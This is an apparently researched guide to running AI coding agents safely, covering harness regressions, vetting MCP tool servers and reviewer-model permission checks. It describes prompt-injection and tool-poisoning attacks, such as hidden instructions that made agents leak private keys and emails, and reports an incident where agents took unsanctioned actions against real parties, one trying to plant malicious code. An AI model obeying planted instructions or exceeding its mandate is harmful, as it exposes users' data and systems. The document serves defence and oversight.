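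Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation. The 26 March bug had passed human and automated code review, several kinds of automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in resumed sessions, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce internally. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. The 16 April instruction had also passed several weeks of internal testing, and Anthropic discovered its effect only after running a broader set of evaluations.

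Fixing the model version would not have protected the billing firm from any of the three changes. Setting the reasoning effort explicitly would have dealt with the first, and staying on an earlier harness release might have avoided the other two. But if the firm had fixed its harness at a release from early April, it could have kept the bug after Anthropic had repaired it. The firm should test each harness release before adopting it, as it would a new model, and not put off the decision indefinitely.

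Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use the same build as the public, and that it will run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's built-in instructions. It also said it will use a waiting period and a gradual rollout for changes that might make the product less intelligent. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that developers also need a signal during an incident, not just a detailed explanation weeks later. An operator can't count on getting that signal, which is another reason to run its own weekly tasks.

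### How much the harness matters

Harnesses change far more often than models. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, studied five open-source harnesses that averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. They ran 35 successive releases of one, Qwen Code, with the same model on the same 50 programming tasks. Later releases did not solve significantly more tasks, but they used nearly twice as many tokens. The project's automated checks missed every specific decline the researchers documented. Declines most often accompanied changes to the code that communicates with the model or manages its context, as the bug of 26 March did.

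*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, October 2026) suggests that the choice of harness usually matters less than the choice of model. Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness with a single tool, and also repeated runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard programming tasks, a repeat changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. A different harness also changed 13%, and a different model changed 26%. On a larger set of tasks, the average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent was 0.2 percentage points.

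Some models' scores differed widely between harnesses. On the larger set, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses, probably in part because OpenCode does not prompt the model to continue when an answer reaches the length limit. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher on the hard tasks in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. Costs varied more than success rates, and with one model the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest.

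These results are compatible with the Claude Code case. Established harnesses perform similarly on average, but a fault in one can do serious harm with a particular model or kind of session. Benchmark agents normally work without a break, so they would not trigger a bug that starts after an idle hour. The billing firm's weekly tasks should copy the way its staff use the agent, including a session that someone leaves over lunch and resumes.

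The weekly set also has to be large enough to detect the changes that matter. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks has only about a 50% chance of detecting a 13-point difference, while one on 445 tasks has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points. Ben Sghaier and colleagues used 50 tasks, so they could have missed sizeable changes between any two releases, although a steady trend over 35 releases would be easier to see. With 50 tasks a week, the billing firm would notice a collapse in performance but would probably miss a modest decline.

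### Predicting which answers will break

An operator could also use the new model for most work and send only the risky cases back to the old one. To do that, it has to predict negative flips. Sheng and Lu tested signals from a single model, such as its confidence in its answer, and signals that compare the two versions, such as how much more probability the new model assigned to its answer than the old model assigned to that same answer.

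They tested these signals on six updates of open models. Five were moderate, such as Llama 3 to 3.1, and they treated the much larger update from Llama 2 to Llama 3 separately. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparisons helped more often on harder mathematics and code.

Prediction was also much harder under realistic conditions. On one multiple-choice test, Sheng and Lu first looked only at questions that the old model had got right. Given one negative flip and one question that the new model also got right, they could use the new model's confidence to pick out the flip 82% to 85% of the time. An operator doesn't know which questions the old model would get right, so the result across all questions is more relevant. There the figure fell to 59–63%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

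Sheng and Lu then simulated sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model:

| Update and task | Negative flips caught by confidence | Negative flips caught by comparing versions | Change in accuracy when comparing versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 to 2.5, school mathematics | 40% | 27% | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, code | 15% | 31% | None |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, code | 0% | 29% | +1.8 points |

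A random 10% of cases would have caught about a tenth of the flips. Catching more flips did not always raise accuracy, because some of the cases sent back were ones only the new model got right. The one clear gain came from catching 5 of 17 flips, and Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing the results.

The models also had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the signals require access to their internal workings, which suppliers of closed models don't provide. The billing firm can't copy the method, but it already uses a cruder version by sending every database change to the old model, which requires no prediction about individual cases.

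### Staying or moving

On everyday fixes, the billing firm loses little by waiting. The old model's 2% failure rate costs $1.92 per fix, or $384 a day. A perfect replacement would save at most that much, and one $20,000 mistake would cancel 52 days of savings. The new model would help more on difficult faults, where its advantage in the firm's tests was worth about $4.90 per fix. It might also be cheaper to run or do work the old model can't.

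But the firm can't wait indefinitely. Suppose it stays on the old model until it gets 60 days' notice, then spends a week on the shadow run, four weeks at a 10% share and two weeks at 50%. That leaves 11 days to find and fix anything that goes wrong. It would do better to start the trial soon after the new model comes out, while it can still choose to keep the old one.

Once the supplier shuts the old version down, the firm can't go back to it. Before that date, the firm should test another model that will remain available, perhaps from a different supplier, so that it can switch to that model if the new one fails.

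## Vetting a tool and what it returns

The billing firm's orchestrator, whichever model it runs on, concludes that the code caused the double charge because a database tool returned two full monthly charges on one invoice and 212 other customers with the same problem. If the tool had returned the wrong rows, the subagent would have changed code that worked.

Suppose the firm's programmers wrote the queries, but the agent reaches the database through a connector that another company publishes. The firm then relies on five things that can fail separately:

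| Part | At the billing firm | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The text that tells the agent what the invoice query does | It misstates what the tool does, or contains instructions to the agent |
| Code | The program that runs the query | It has a bug, or sends data somewhere it shouldn't |
| Server and owner | The computer that runs the code and the company that controls it | The owner abandons the project, or an attacker takes over the owner's account |
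| Credentials | The database login | The login allows more than the query needs |
| Returned data | The invoice lines and any notes attached to them | The data is old or incomplete, or includes text that a stranger wrote |

Even a perfect audit of the code would not make the returned data safe, because customers write some of the text in the database.

### The Model Context Protocol

The connector uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard for connecting agents to tools. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024, and products including ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot have adopted it, according to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*.

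In MCP, a program called a server offers tools, and a client inside the harness connects to it. The client requests a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and the inputs it takes. The client puts the descriptions into the model's context window. The model picks a tool and writes the inputs, and the client sends the call to the server and passes the result back to the model. The model therefore reads text from the server both before it chooses a tool and after the tool has run.

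The current specification dates from 28 July 2026 and separates what developers "must" do from what they "should" do. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), servers must validate inputs, control access, limit how often clients call them and clean up their outputs. Clients must treat a server's annotations, such as a label that marks a tool as read-only, as untrusted unless they trust the server. The specification recommends but does not require that a person be able to refuse any call, and that the client show the inputs before it sends them and ask for confirmation before sensitive operations.

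Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes access control through logins optional. If a server uses it, the protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the server to accept only access tokens issued for that server and forbids it to pass a client's token to another service.

The standard cannot make anyone comply, as the US National Security Agency notes in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from May that predates the July revision. The agency also warns that a server users have already approved can often gain new abilities without further approval. The billing firm therefore has to find out for itself which of the rules its connector and harness follow.

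### How tools have misled agents

In April 2025, two researchers at the security company Invariant Labs described an attack they named tool poisoning (*MCP Security Notification*, 2025). They built a tool that added two numbers and hid instructions in its description telling the agent to read private files and include their contents in the call. When they connected the tool to Cursor, a programming agent, Cursor sent it a settings file and the private keys that log a user in to other computers. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but the approval window did not show the key being sent.

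In a second experiment, the agent had a trusted email tool and a poisoned calculator whose description contained false instructions about the email tool. The agent sent the user's emails to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. This kind of attack can work without the agent calling the malicious tool, so the billing firm should disconnect tools it doesn't need instead of leaving them connected but unused.

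A server can also behave well until the user has approved it. The NSA's guidance describes a demonstration in which researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp tool and a malicious server. The malicious server presented a harmless description at installation, then replaced it after its second use with one that led the agent to expose the user's messages. Invariant Labs calls this kind of change a "rug pull" and compares it to malicious updates in public code libraries.

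Attackers can also get their code loaded under someone else's name. According to the NSA, some orchestrators looked up tool names in public registries as well as in local files, and attackers exploited name collisions to make them run the wrong code. If the billing firm's settings identify a tool only as "invoice-db", a stranger's package with the same name might load instead. MCP doesn't solve this problem, because tool names are only supposed to be unique within one server, and two servers can have the same name.

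### How common bad tools are

In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected the entire public MCP registry in August 2026 and scanned the source code of 14,353 of its 21,643 servers for eight kinds of weakness. The scan found no tool poisoning, which puts the rate of obvious poisoning below about 0.03%, but it could have missed disguised instructions.

A July audit, *Exposed by Design* (2026), found far more tool poisoning, on 47 of 414 live servers (11%). The audit tested running servers found through internet scans, package sites and other public sources, while the other study examined source code from the registry. Scanners also raise false alarms. When Kraishan checked samples of the findings by hand, 39 of 42 warnings about unpinned dependencies (outside code with no fixed version) were correct, but only 7 of 42 warnings about command injection were. Some of the 47 servers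 may therefore be harmless. The billing firm can't use either study to estimate the risk from its own connector.

Ordinary carelessness is easier to measure. After correcting for false alarms, Kraishan estimates that 6.8% of the scanned servers were open to the network without proper access controls. About 0.5% passed a caller's token on to another service, which the specification forbids.

Unannounced changes are much more common than either. Of 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51% had changed what they advertised, and 41% had done so at least once while keeping the same identifiers. If the billing firm picked five of the 8,900 at random, there would be a 93% chance that at least one had made such a silent change. A smaller number, 370, had moved to a different host under the same name, which is more worrying. Kraishan believes most of these were routine migrations, but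 neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

The registry also doesn't record the individual tool descriptions that the agent reads, so a server's owner could rewrite all of them without the registry showing any change.

Popularity is a poor guide to safety. The scanner found a serious weakness in 7.5% of the most popular tenth of servers and 18.6% of the second-least popular tenth, but the rates in between rose and fell with no clear pattern. Stars, age, size, licence and recent maintenance together explained little of the variation. Version history was more informative, since servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious finding. Kraishan suggests that careless development may cause both the silent changes and the weaknesses. Users' judgement may not help much either. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) cites user studies in which people widely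 struggled to identify malicious servers.

### Prompt injection

Tool poisoning is a form of prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants text in material an agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a database record, so that the agent takes it for an instruction. The attack works because a model receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and the tool's output in the same context window, and the words don't prove who wrote them. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, says language models "will trust anything that can send them convincing sounding tokens".

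At the billing firm, a customer could write in the complaint form that the manager has approved a $5,000 refund and that the agent should send it now. The database tool would return the complaint exactly as typed. Even if the tool's description were accurate, its code clean and its publisher honest, the agent would still be reading an instruction written by the customer.

To protect the firm, the orchestrator must treat tool output as information with no authority to command. It can use the complaint as evidence that the customer wants $5,000, but not as permission to pay.

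OpenAI builds this rule into its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that each instruction has an authority level, which determines what the model should do when instructions conflict. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on a 2025 version, gives the order as platform, developer, user and guideline, with untrusted data ignored by default. Tool output counts as untrusted data. OpenAI announced in October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, that it had reorganised the document around five values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in practice, so tool output has probably not gained any authority.

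The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude also says that Claude should treat instructions in documents, search results and tool outputs as information, and take its directions from the people and organisations it is working for.

Messages from subagents need the same treatment. An orchestrator can give a subagent instructions, within limits that the operator sets, but the subagent can't give instructions back. If a work report ends with "now delete the old pricing table", the orchestrator should treat that as a recommendation. If the report adds that the manager approved the deletion, the orchestrator should treat that as an unverified claim and look for the approval somewhere the subagent can't write. Otherwise a planted instruction in a customer's complaint could pass into a subagent's report, and the orchestrator could mistake it for a colleague's advice. The NSA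 advises operators never to trust output implicitly, even from components they have already vetted.

An agent can follow some of the instructions it finds. If a project's setup file gives the command that runs the tests, the subagent can use it, because the firm asked for tested code. A useful check is whether the firm's own request already covers the action, as it does here but wouldn't for sending $5,000. The answer is less clear if the setup file says to install an extra package first, because the request arguably covers that too, but the package might be malicious.

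The rule also describes how developers want their models to behave, and the models don't always comply. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that OpenAI's tests showed better resistance to direct prompt injection, in which the attacker writes to the model. The billing firm's problem is indirect injection, in which the attacker's text arrives inside a tool's output, so the improvement is only weak evidence that the model would resist it.

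The firm can instead measure its own system by putting harmless instructions into fake customer records, such as a request to include a certain word in the work report, and counting how often the agent obeys. If the agent ignores 59 different instructions in a row, the firm can be 95% confident that the agent would obey fewer than 5% of instructions like those. A real attacker would keep trying until some wording worked, so the firm should also limit the agent's credentials and screen tool output automatically.

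### When an honest tool returns the wrong thing

Most wrong results don't involve an attacker. Suppose the database tool reads a copy of the database that updates every night. If a clerk refunds the customer's $250 at ten in the morning, the agent still sees an overcharge at noon and prepares a second refund. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July revision requires servers to state how long certain results stay fresh, including lists of tools. It doesn't cover the results of tool calls, so the firm should make its query also return when the copy was last updated, and have the agent check the live database before any payment.

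An empty result is easy to misread. A search for double-charged customers may return no rows because there are none, or because it used the wrong date format or ran under a login that can't see the payments table. A partial result is even harder to notice. If the tool returns at most 100 rows, the agent will miss any double-charged customers beyond the first 100. The firm can have the tool report how many records it searched and how many matched, and return an error when a search fails. MCP provides an error flag for this purpose, but it helps only if the tool's programmer uses it.

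The billing firm can also check this search against a case it already knows. The customer who complained paid twice, so if she is missing from the results, the search is wrong.

Success messages can mislead in a similar way. A payment function that returns "accepted" may only have queued the refund, and the bank could reject it an hour later. When an MCP server marks a result "complete", the server has finished responding, but the money may not have moved. The agent should check the payment record afterwards and report the refund as paid only if the record shows that it was.

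The opposite can happen if the connection breaks after the refund has gone through but before the reply arrives. Under the July revision, the client must resend a lost request with a new ID. The payment function could then process the repeated request as a new refund and pay the customer $250 twice. The NSA notes that MCP does not itself ensure that repeating an operation is harmless. The firm can prevent the second payment by giving each refund its own reference number and having the payment function refuse any number it has already processed.

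Tools also disappear. *Exposed by Design* confirmed 464 active servers in one of its July runs, and 193 of them (42%) were missing from the next run three days later. The firm should instruct the orchestrator to stop and report when a tool is missing, rather than fill in the invoice from memory or switch to a similar tool that nobody has vetted.

Automatic format checks catch few of these errors, because $500 and $250 are both valid amounts. The orchestrator might notice that a result makes no sense, but the firm shouldn't count on it. Models such as Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims unchecked, and may be just as uncritical of a database. The firm can test this in a sandbox by giving its orchestrator an outdated invoice, an empty list and a false payment confirmation, and recording which it questions.

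### Vetting the database tool

The firm first identifies the connector's publisher, finds the connector through the publisher's own site, and records the exact package and address. It then checks that someone still maintains the connector. The NSA warns that many popular MCP servers no longer have active maintainers, and recommends the strictest available code review for new ones. Because the invoices are private, the firm also runs the server on its own machines, as the agency advises.

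Next, the firm fixes the version and takes a fingerprint of it. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if even one character of the file changes. Invariant Labs recommends using one to check tool descriptions, and Kraishan recommends fixing the package's fingerprint and the server's address. The firm should do both, and include the inputs that each tool accepts. Another reason to run the connector locally is that if it ran on the publisher's computers, the firm could fingerprint only what the server sent, and the publisher could change the code without changing the description.

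The harness should compare fingerprints every time it loads the tools and block the connector if they differ. It can't rely on the server to report changes. MCP servers that offer change notices should send them to clients that have asked for them, but a malicious server is unlikely to send a notice that would expose its attack.

Someone then has to review each change before the firm accepts it. Kraishan found that among servers that changed, the median gap between changed versions was one day, so a firm that adopted every release could spend a lot of time on reviews. The firm would do better to stay on a version it has vetted until it has a reason to update, such as a fix for a flaw that attackers know about.

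The firm also tests the connector on a copy of the database with fake customers, for whom it knows every correct answer:

| Test | Correct result | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The $500 invoice | Two charges, $200 and $300 | Wrong or missing rows |
| A real account with no invoices | No rows, and confirmation that the account exists | An empty result with no explanation |
| An account number that doesn't exist | An error | A failed search that looks like "none found" |
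| A search that matches 213 customers | All 213, or the first page and the total | Results cut off at a limit |
| An invoice changed one minute ago | The new amount and the time of the data | Stale data |
| A complaint with a harmless planted instruction | The tool returns the text; the agent does not obey it | An agent that takes orders from data |

A fixed query doesn't vary from run to run as an agent does, so the firm learns more from testing it on unusual records than from running the $500 invoice 300 times. The test with the planted instruction does need repeated runs, because it also tests the agent.

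Finally, the firm starts with read-only access. In March, Model Context Protocol (2026) suggested that clients might automatically approve a tool labelled read-only if it comes from a trusted server, and ask for confirmation before using one labelled destructive. Those labels help a client decide when to interrupt the user, but they can't stop a tool from writing to a database. The firm therefore gives the connector a login that can only read invoices, so the database will reject any change even if the tool's description, code and label are all wrong.

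Three weeks later, the fingerprints stop matching because the publisher has released a new version. It fixes a bug in date searches and adds customers' notes to every invoice result. The new description states both changes accurately, and the programmers find nothing malicious in the code. But the orchestrator would now read customer-written text every time it looked up an amount. The firm repeats its tests, accepts the new version for the bug fix, and turns the notes off.

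## Deciding what a delegate may do without asking

A read-only login limits what the billing firm's agents can do through one tool. But to fix the double charge and refund the customer, an agent has to change code and move money. The firm can control such actions in four ways. It can set limits in advance with rules and a sandbox. It can ask a person to approve each risky action. It can have a separate model, called a reviewer model, approve or refuse those actions instead. Or it can give each delegate a credential, such as a login or an access token, that allows less than the delegating agent's own.

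### When access exceeds the mandate

An agent's mandate is what the operator wants it to do, as distinct from its access, which is what the system lets it do. The nine runs in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its scope were part of a larger exercise in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge. In its *Incident Report*, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, spread over 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm.

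AISI had opened the internet connection so that the agents could download tools, and none of them broke out of its sandbox. Their mandate was to solve the challenge, but their access covered the whole internet. Nobody had told them not to use it for other things, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed to be told. AISI had accepted this risk with earlier models and admits it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. It now requires a justification for internet access and is introducing monitoring that can block an action during a run.

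The rate of 10 in 122, like the earlier figure for Mythos 5, doesn't apply to ordinary business use, but the billing firm could easily make the same mistake. If its subagent needs one software package from one website, the quickest solution is to turn on internet access, which also lets the subagent contact every other website.

### Fixed rules and sandboxes

A fixed rule allows or blocks an action based on its form. For example, the firm might allow the command that runs the tests and block the one that publishes code. A sandbox applies the same limits whatever command the agent runs. Neither depends on the agent's reasons, so an agent can't get past them by arguing.

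These limits make agents less successful and more expensive to run. In *Permission Denied*, a study for the company Accomplish AI, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 coding agents 89 tasks, three times each, first without restrictions and then under limits like those of a strict corporate network. Under the limits, the agents could reach only a short list of websites, could write to only a few folders and had no administrator rights. Any program they started inherited the same limits. Every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the cost per task rose by 16% to 167%.

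Seven of the tasks required something the policy forbade, so the limits made them impossible. That accounts for at most 7.9 points of any agent's loss, so Claude Sonnet 5, which lost 18.3, must also have done worse on tasks it could still have finished. The agents learned of the limits only from error messages. In many of the extra failures, the agent kept trying until time ran out or finished with a wrong solution. A firm might recover some of the loss by describing the limits in its instructions, but the experiment didn't test this.

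Rules also fail when people write them too broadly. A rule that allows every command beginning with "python" allows almost anything, because a Python script can, for example, delete files. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that a sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI had written that rule, presumably because they were tired of approving harmless scripts one at a time.

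### Human approval

Approval fatigue sets in when people see so many requests that they stop reading them. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To find out whether people also approve dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

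The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). Claude Code's auto mode, which uses a reviewer model, blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic designed and paid for the study, and it sells the product that did better. The testers worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than an engineer at work, but they also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Each tester saw only one dangerous command. The comparison leaves out harmless commands, so it doesn't show how many of those either side would have blocked. These limits make 13.6% a poor estimate for the billing firm's own programmers, but they could hardly account for the whole 75-point gap.

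Reading every prompt that a reviewer model has already approved would also add little. The testers stopped six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through.

People may review requests better if they see fewer of them and can understand them. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject some plans as a matter of taste, but they evidently read them. The billing firm should therefore show a clerk the invoice and ask whether to refund $250 to a named customer, rather than ask the clerk to approve a line of code that calls the payment function.

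### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans on 14 August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March, explains the design. Every action that the agent proposes falls into one of three tiers:

| Tier | Actions | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading and searching files; anything the user's own narrow rules allow | The action runs at once |
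| 2 | Creating and editing files inside the project folder | The action runs at once, and people can review or reverse it later through version control |
| 3 | Everything else, including terminal commands, web requests, outside tools, files elsewhere on the computer and starting a subagent | The reviewer model decides |

Auto mode ignores broad approval rules, such as the one for "python", because they would let the commands that can do the most damage run without review.

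The reviewer makes its decision in two stages:

1. It gives a quick yes or no, without reasoning, under instructions to block if in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs.
2. If it blocks the action, it reads the same material again, reasons step by step and makes the final decision.

The second stage reviews only actions that the first has blocked. It can only lift blocks, so it reduces false alarms but also lets more dangerous actions through.

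The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Auto mode removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue the reviewer into a bad decision. It also removes the tools' outputs to protect the reviewer from prompt injection, but without them the reviewer can't always tell where the agent got its information. If the agent tries to cancel job 4417, a number the user never mentioned, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found it in a database or made it up. Anthropic has since given the reviewer a few facts, such as whether the agent is about to send code to a public or a private repository.

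When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent learns why and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person. Anthropic has also added "hard denies" for actions such as sending secrets outside the company, which the reviewer should refuse even if the user asks for them.

Subagents need extra checks because they receive the orchestrator's message in place of the user's. Suppose a manager asks the billing firm's orchestrator why a customer paid twice, and the orchestrator tells a subagent to delete the duplicate charge from the live database. Inside the subagent, the deletion looks authorised. Auto mode therefore reviews the instruction before the subagent starts, while the reviewer can still compare it with the manager's question, and can refuse the handover.

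When the subagent finishes, the reviewer checks everything it did, in case something the subagent read misled it. If the reviewer finds a problem, the orchestrator still receives the result, with a security warning attached. This check can make the orchestrator more careful about what it does next but can't undo what the subagent has already done.

### Anthropic's results

In March, Anthropic reported tests of auto mode on three sets of actions:

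| Actions | After the first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | 8.5% false alarms | 0.4% false alarms |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number". It is based on about nine missed actions out of 52, so the 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 30%. The sample may also make the reviewer look more reliable than it is, because it leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. All 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards.

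In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, the reviewer might treat a user's request that the agent clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the change's history.

The 11% miss rate in the August study does not show that auto mode had improved since March, because the study used clearly dangerous commands. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This difference is also hard to interpret, because a model graded the sessions and people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

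Two outside organisations also tested auto mode with Anthropic. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote artificial attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the reviewer in response. The reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across all the attacks, including some Anthropic had never seen.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's equivalent. But only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models without a reviewer, so the test can't show how much auto mode adds.

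### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's Codex can act freely inside a sandbox but must request approval for any action that crosses the sandbox's boundary. Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, sends those requests to a reviewer model instead of a person. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox stays the same.

Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from the company's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, users would have faced 720 interruptions instead of three. The figures don't include how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes.

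To estimate that, Trębacz and colleagues measured recall, the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer stops:

| Test set | Recall |
|---|---|
| Artificial cases of an agent doing more than the user wanted | 90.3% |
| Artificial prompt injections that run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data | 99.3% |
| All types of artificial prompt injection, including those that delete or alter data | 90.2% |
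| MonitoringBench (Hard), which counts a run as caught if the reviewer would refuse any action in it | 96.1% |

Most of the extra misses in the broader prompt-injection set were reportedly not very serious. The reviewer also approved 99.1% of the real requests that users had approved.

Auto-review's reviewer has access to more information than auto mode's reviewer. It receives tool outputs and the agent's visible messages, but not the agent's hidden reasoning, and it can look things up. This access would let it check who owns job 4417, but could also expose it to an attacker's text.

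OpenAI says Auto-review does not guarantee security. Its testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands that the user had not approved. Auto-review also doesn't protect against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions. If the reviewer receives too many routine requests, OpenAI advises operators to adjust the sandbox first. At the billing firm, that could mean adding one scratch folder that the agent may write to.

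### Why an independent test found 81% missed

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 requests that made the user's aim clear but not its limits. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up old files without saying whose. The agents took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far (95% confidence interval: 73.8% to 87.4%).

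Part of the difference from Anthropic's 17% comes from the second tier, edits to files inside the project, which the reviewer doesn't check. These made up 93 of the 253 actions, because agents often edited a file to get the same result when the usual command was unavailable. But among the 160 actions that reached the reviewer, it still missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

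Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the requests. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave the same 128 tasks to newer versions of Claude Code and Codex and to Alibaba's Qwen Code. Claude Code's reviewer missed 54% of out-of-scope actions, Codex's missed 93% and Qwen Code's missed 80%. Each reviewed only its own agent's actions, so these figures can't be used to rank the products. But 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in the tool outputs. For example, the answer key might allow the agent to delete only the user's own files, though nobody had told the agent or the reviewer about that limit.

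A cautious reviewer might still have blocked some of these actions and asked. But even a more capable reviewer can't enforce a rule it has never seen. When Yang and colleagues substituted a stronger model, misses rose slightly for Codex and Qwen Code. Misses fell from 10 to 1 for Claude Code, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. In another test, Claude Code with the stronger model also blocked 134 of 224 authorised actions, up from 23.

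Stating the limits worked much better. Yang and colleagues added a statement of what the agent could change and replayed the same actions:

| Reviewer | Missed, original request | Missed, limits stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

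Some of the remaining misses occurred because Codex's reviewer approved actions it had rated as poorly authorised. In one run, it gave 30 medium-risk actions that rating but approved 16 of them, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible. An operator that writes its own review policy should make clear that low risk does not replace permission.

The statements also helped the agents themselves. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the limits stated, none of them proposed an out-of-scope action, and Claude Code's share of fully correct results rose from 25% to 94%. Real instructions will not work this well, because Yang and colleagues wrote theirs from the answer key and an operator will forget something. Even so, the billing firm can easily add a sentence to the instruction "fix the double charge", stating that the subagent may read any invoice and change the proration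 code on a new branch, but may not change customer records.

The published miss rates therefore measure different things:

| Test | Who ran or paid for it | Dangerous actions in the test | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, March | Anthropic | 52 that its own staff had noticed | 17% |
| Auto mode, August | Anthropic, through a paid vendor | 1,053 showings of a clearly dangerous command | 11% |
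| Auto-review, April | OpenAI | Artificial cases | 1–10% |
| Auto mode, April | Ji and colleagues, independently | Actions beyond limits that the request left unclear | 81% |
| Three products, November | Yang and colleagues, at four universities | The same kind | 54–93% |

An operator can expect something nearer the top of the table if it gives precise instructions, and nearer the bottom if it gives vague ones like "clean up the old records".

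### Ten dangerous actions in 10,000

A reviewer's false alarms, like a checker's, outnumber its correct blocks when dangerous actions are rare. Suppose the billing firm's agents take 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. At the rates Anthropic reported in March, the reviewer stops about eight of the 10. It also blocks 0.4% of the 9,990 harmless actions, or about 40, so only about one block in six is correct.

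If the firm sent all 48 blocked actions to a clerk, the clerk would find that five out of six were fine and would soon approve them all by habit. Auto mode partly avoids this by telling the agent about the block instead. The agent usually finds another way, so a false alarm leads to one retry.

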